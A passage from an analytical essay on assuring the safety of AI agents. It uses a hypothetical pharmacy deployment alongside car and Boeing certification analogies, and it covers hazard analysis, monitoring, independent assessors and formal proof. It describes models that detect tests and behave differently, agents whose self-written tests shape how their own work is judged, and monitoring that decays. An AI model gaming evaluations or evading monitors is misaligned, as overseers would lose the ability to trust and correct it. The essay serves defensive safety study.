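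STPA has limits here too. Two analysts can draw the same system differently and so find different hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for finding causes specific to AI, but it works through only a simple arrangement of controller and process, and does not fully cover groups of agents or models that change their own training.

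### Monitoring a fast system

Carmakers can learn from incidents and repair a whole fleet, and the pharmacy can record what its agent does. The lesson of learning from incidents applies to agents with changes, mainly because an agent can do so much before anyone reacts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their internal agents after a session ends. A warning may arrive after the agent's code is already in use.

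Suppose the pharmacy's monitor takes 30 minutes to flag a suspicious session. That may be quick enough to catch a bad change to a web page, which a programmer can undo, but it is far too slow for a leak of customer records, which could take seconds and can't be reversed. So the pharmacy needs to block irreversible actions until something has checked them, and rely on later review only for mistakes it can undo.

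Monitoring can also get worse without anyone noticing. Staff may switch off rules that produce only false alarms or grant exceptions to save time, and the number of changes may grow faster than the number of reviewers. If the agent writes many of the tests, its habits gradually become the standard for judging its later work. The pharmacy could guard against this by keeping some tests that the agent cannot see or edit, and planting known problems to check that the monitor still finds them.

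Some harms are too serious for this kind of learning. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in their 2024 report that recovering from failures is unsuitable as a main strategy where a failure would be irreversible or affect society as a whole. Monitoring can give early warnings of these harms and record near misses, but the assessor needs good evidence before release.

### Independent and informed assessors

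Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies' safety policies with Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft, because the companies write the policies, run the tests and enforce the results themselves. They recommend outside evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the developer. They admit they have no proof that AI companies are drifting towards an accident, since staff departures and revised policies could also mean the companies are learning. AI companies also discuss their risks much more openly than Boeing did.

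Their recommendation is sound even if the comparison is imperfect, but it needs changes for AI. The people who build the newest models have much of the knowledge needed to assess them. An independent outsider with no access may be badly informed, and one who relies on the developer for every test may be easy to mislead, even if well informed. Guaranteed access to models and records would help with both problems. In their review of DeepMind's scheming case, Barrett and colleagues had to infer what the system was and where it was intended to be used, and they ask that reviewers be given a description of both.

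The pharmacy has a smaller version of this problem. The team that asked for the browser should not be the only one to approve it. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people appointed to play devil's advocate had little effect when others saw their dissent as a formality. A critic at the pharmacy would need access to the agent's records, protection from retaliation and the power to delay the change.

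AI models can take part in an assessment. The pharmacy's agent might write the tests or summarise the evidence about its own behaviour, and another model might search for hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and finds dangers including unrecorded uses of the model and reports sent out with unresolved errors. An assessor who uses AI must therefore check the tool as well as the agent.

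### What proof could add

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want something stronger than tests and outside checks. In a survey of work on loss of control, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) and Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) as arguing that people need provably safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is accurate.

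The pharmacy might specify that no prescription leaves its network without the customer's consent. Suppose the world model used in the proof includes email and the browser but omits the error reports that the pharmacy's software automatically sends to another company. The proof could be valid even though the agent leaks prescriptions in those reports. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative.

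AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs, which changes part of this argument. That work used to be a good reason to verify only small, stable programs. Now the pharmacy could verify the software that enforces its permissions, and again after every update. It could also use proof tools to explore a draft specification. For example, it could check whether the rules allow a prescription to leave the network in any form. The tool might find a route that nobody had considered, provided the model of the network included that route.

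Proofs that take little effort to produce still don't show whether the pharmacy has described the world correctly or asked for the right thing. People would have to spend more of their time on those questions. An AI model could draft the specification as well as the code, but one misunderstanding might then appear in both, and the proof would show only that the code matched the specification. For now, proof is most promising for small rules around the model, such as those Doshi and colleagues propose, because people can read and debate the whole specification.

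### Where the analogies break

A carmaker can restrict an automated car's operational design domain and then use traffic records to estimate what the car will encounter there. A general-purpose model has no such bounded domain, because its users can ask for anything in any language. A pharmacy that deploys the model as an agent can restore part of the boundary by limiting the agent's tools and tasks. Certifying the model itself therefore differs much more from certifying a car than certifying the pharmacy's use of it does.

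Boeing could specify every movement MCAS should make, even though it specified the wrong ones. A general-purpose model can't be specified that completely, but a pharmacy using one can still list outcomes it will not accept, such as a leaked prescription, and check for them. These checks work better for clear-cut harms than for bad advice or poor judgement.

A model's behaviour comes from training, and engineers cannot read it as they could read the logic of MCAS. Boeing could change one rule and explain why MCAS would no longer repeat its command. Further training can alter several properties of a model at once, so its developer has to retest it more widely.

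A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, but investigators could find that software. A model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In the RobotCorp exercise, Barrett and colleagues rated this as a serious objection to claims about what the model cannot do, but irrelevant to the parts of their case that relied on controls. A filter that blocks every prescription works the same way whether or not the model detects the test, although the pharmacy still has to test that the filter is hard to evade.

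AI models also change more often than aircraft. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for a regulator to examine each important change, while a developer may replace a model several times a year. Even an improved model can cause errors if its users have adapted to the old one's flaws. Shaw describes software for measuring silicon wafers whose users had learned to compensate for its errors, so that correcting an error made their own results wrong. Similarly, the pharmacy might have told its agent to double every estimate of how long a task will take because the old model's estimates were too low. With a more accurate model, the same instruction would make the estimates twice as long as they should be.

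The hardest difference is that assessors may be less capable than the system they assess. FAA engineers did not have the full facts about MCAS, but they could have understood them. A programmer at the pharmacy may be unable to follow a clever change even with all the code and plenty of time. The pharmacy can respond by accepting only work that its staff or trusted software can check. It would then lose some of the benefit of a very capable agent, and competitors who accepted more would put pressure on it to relax the rule.
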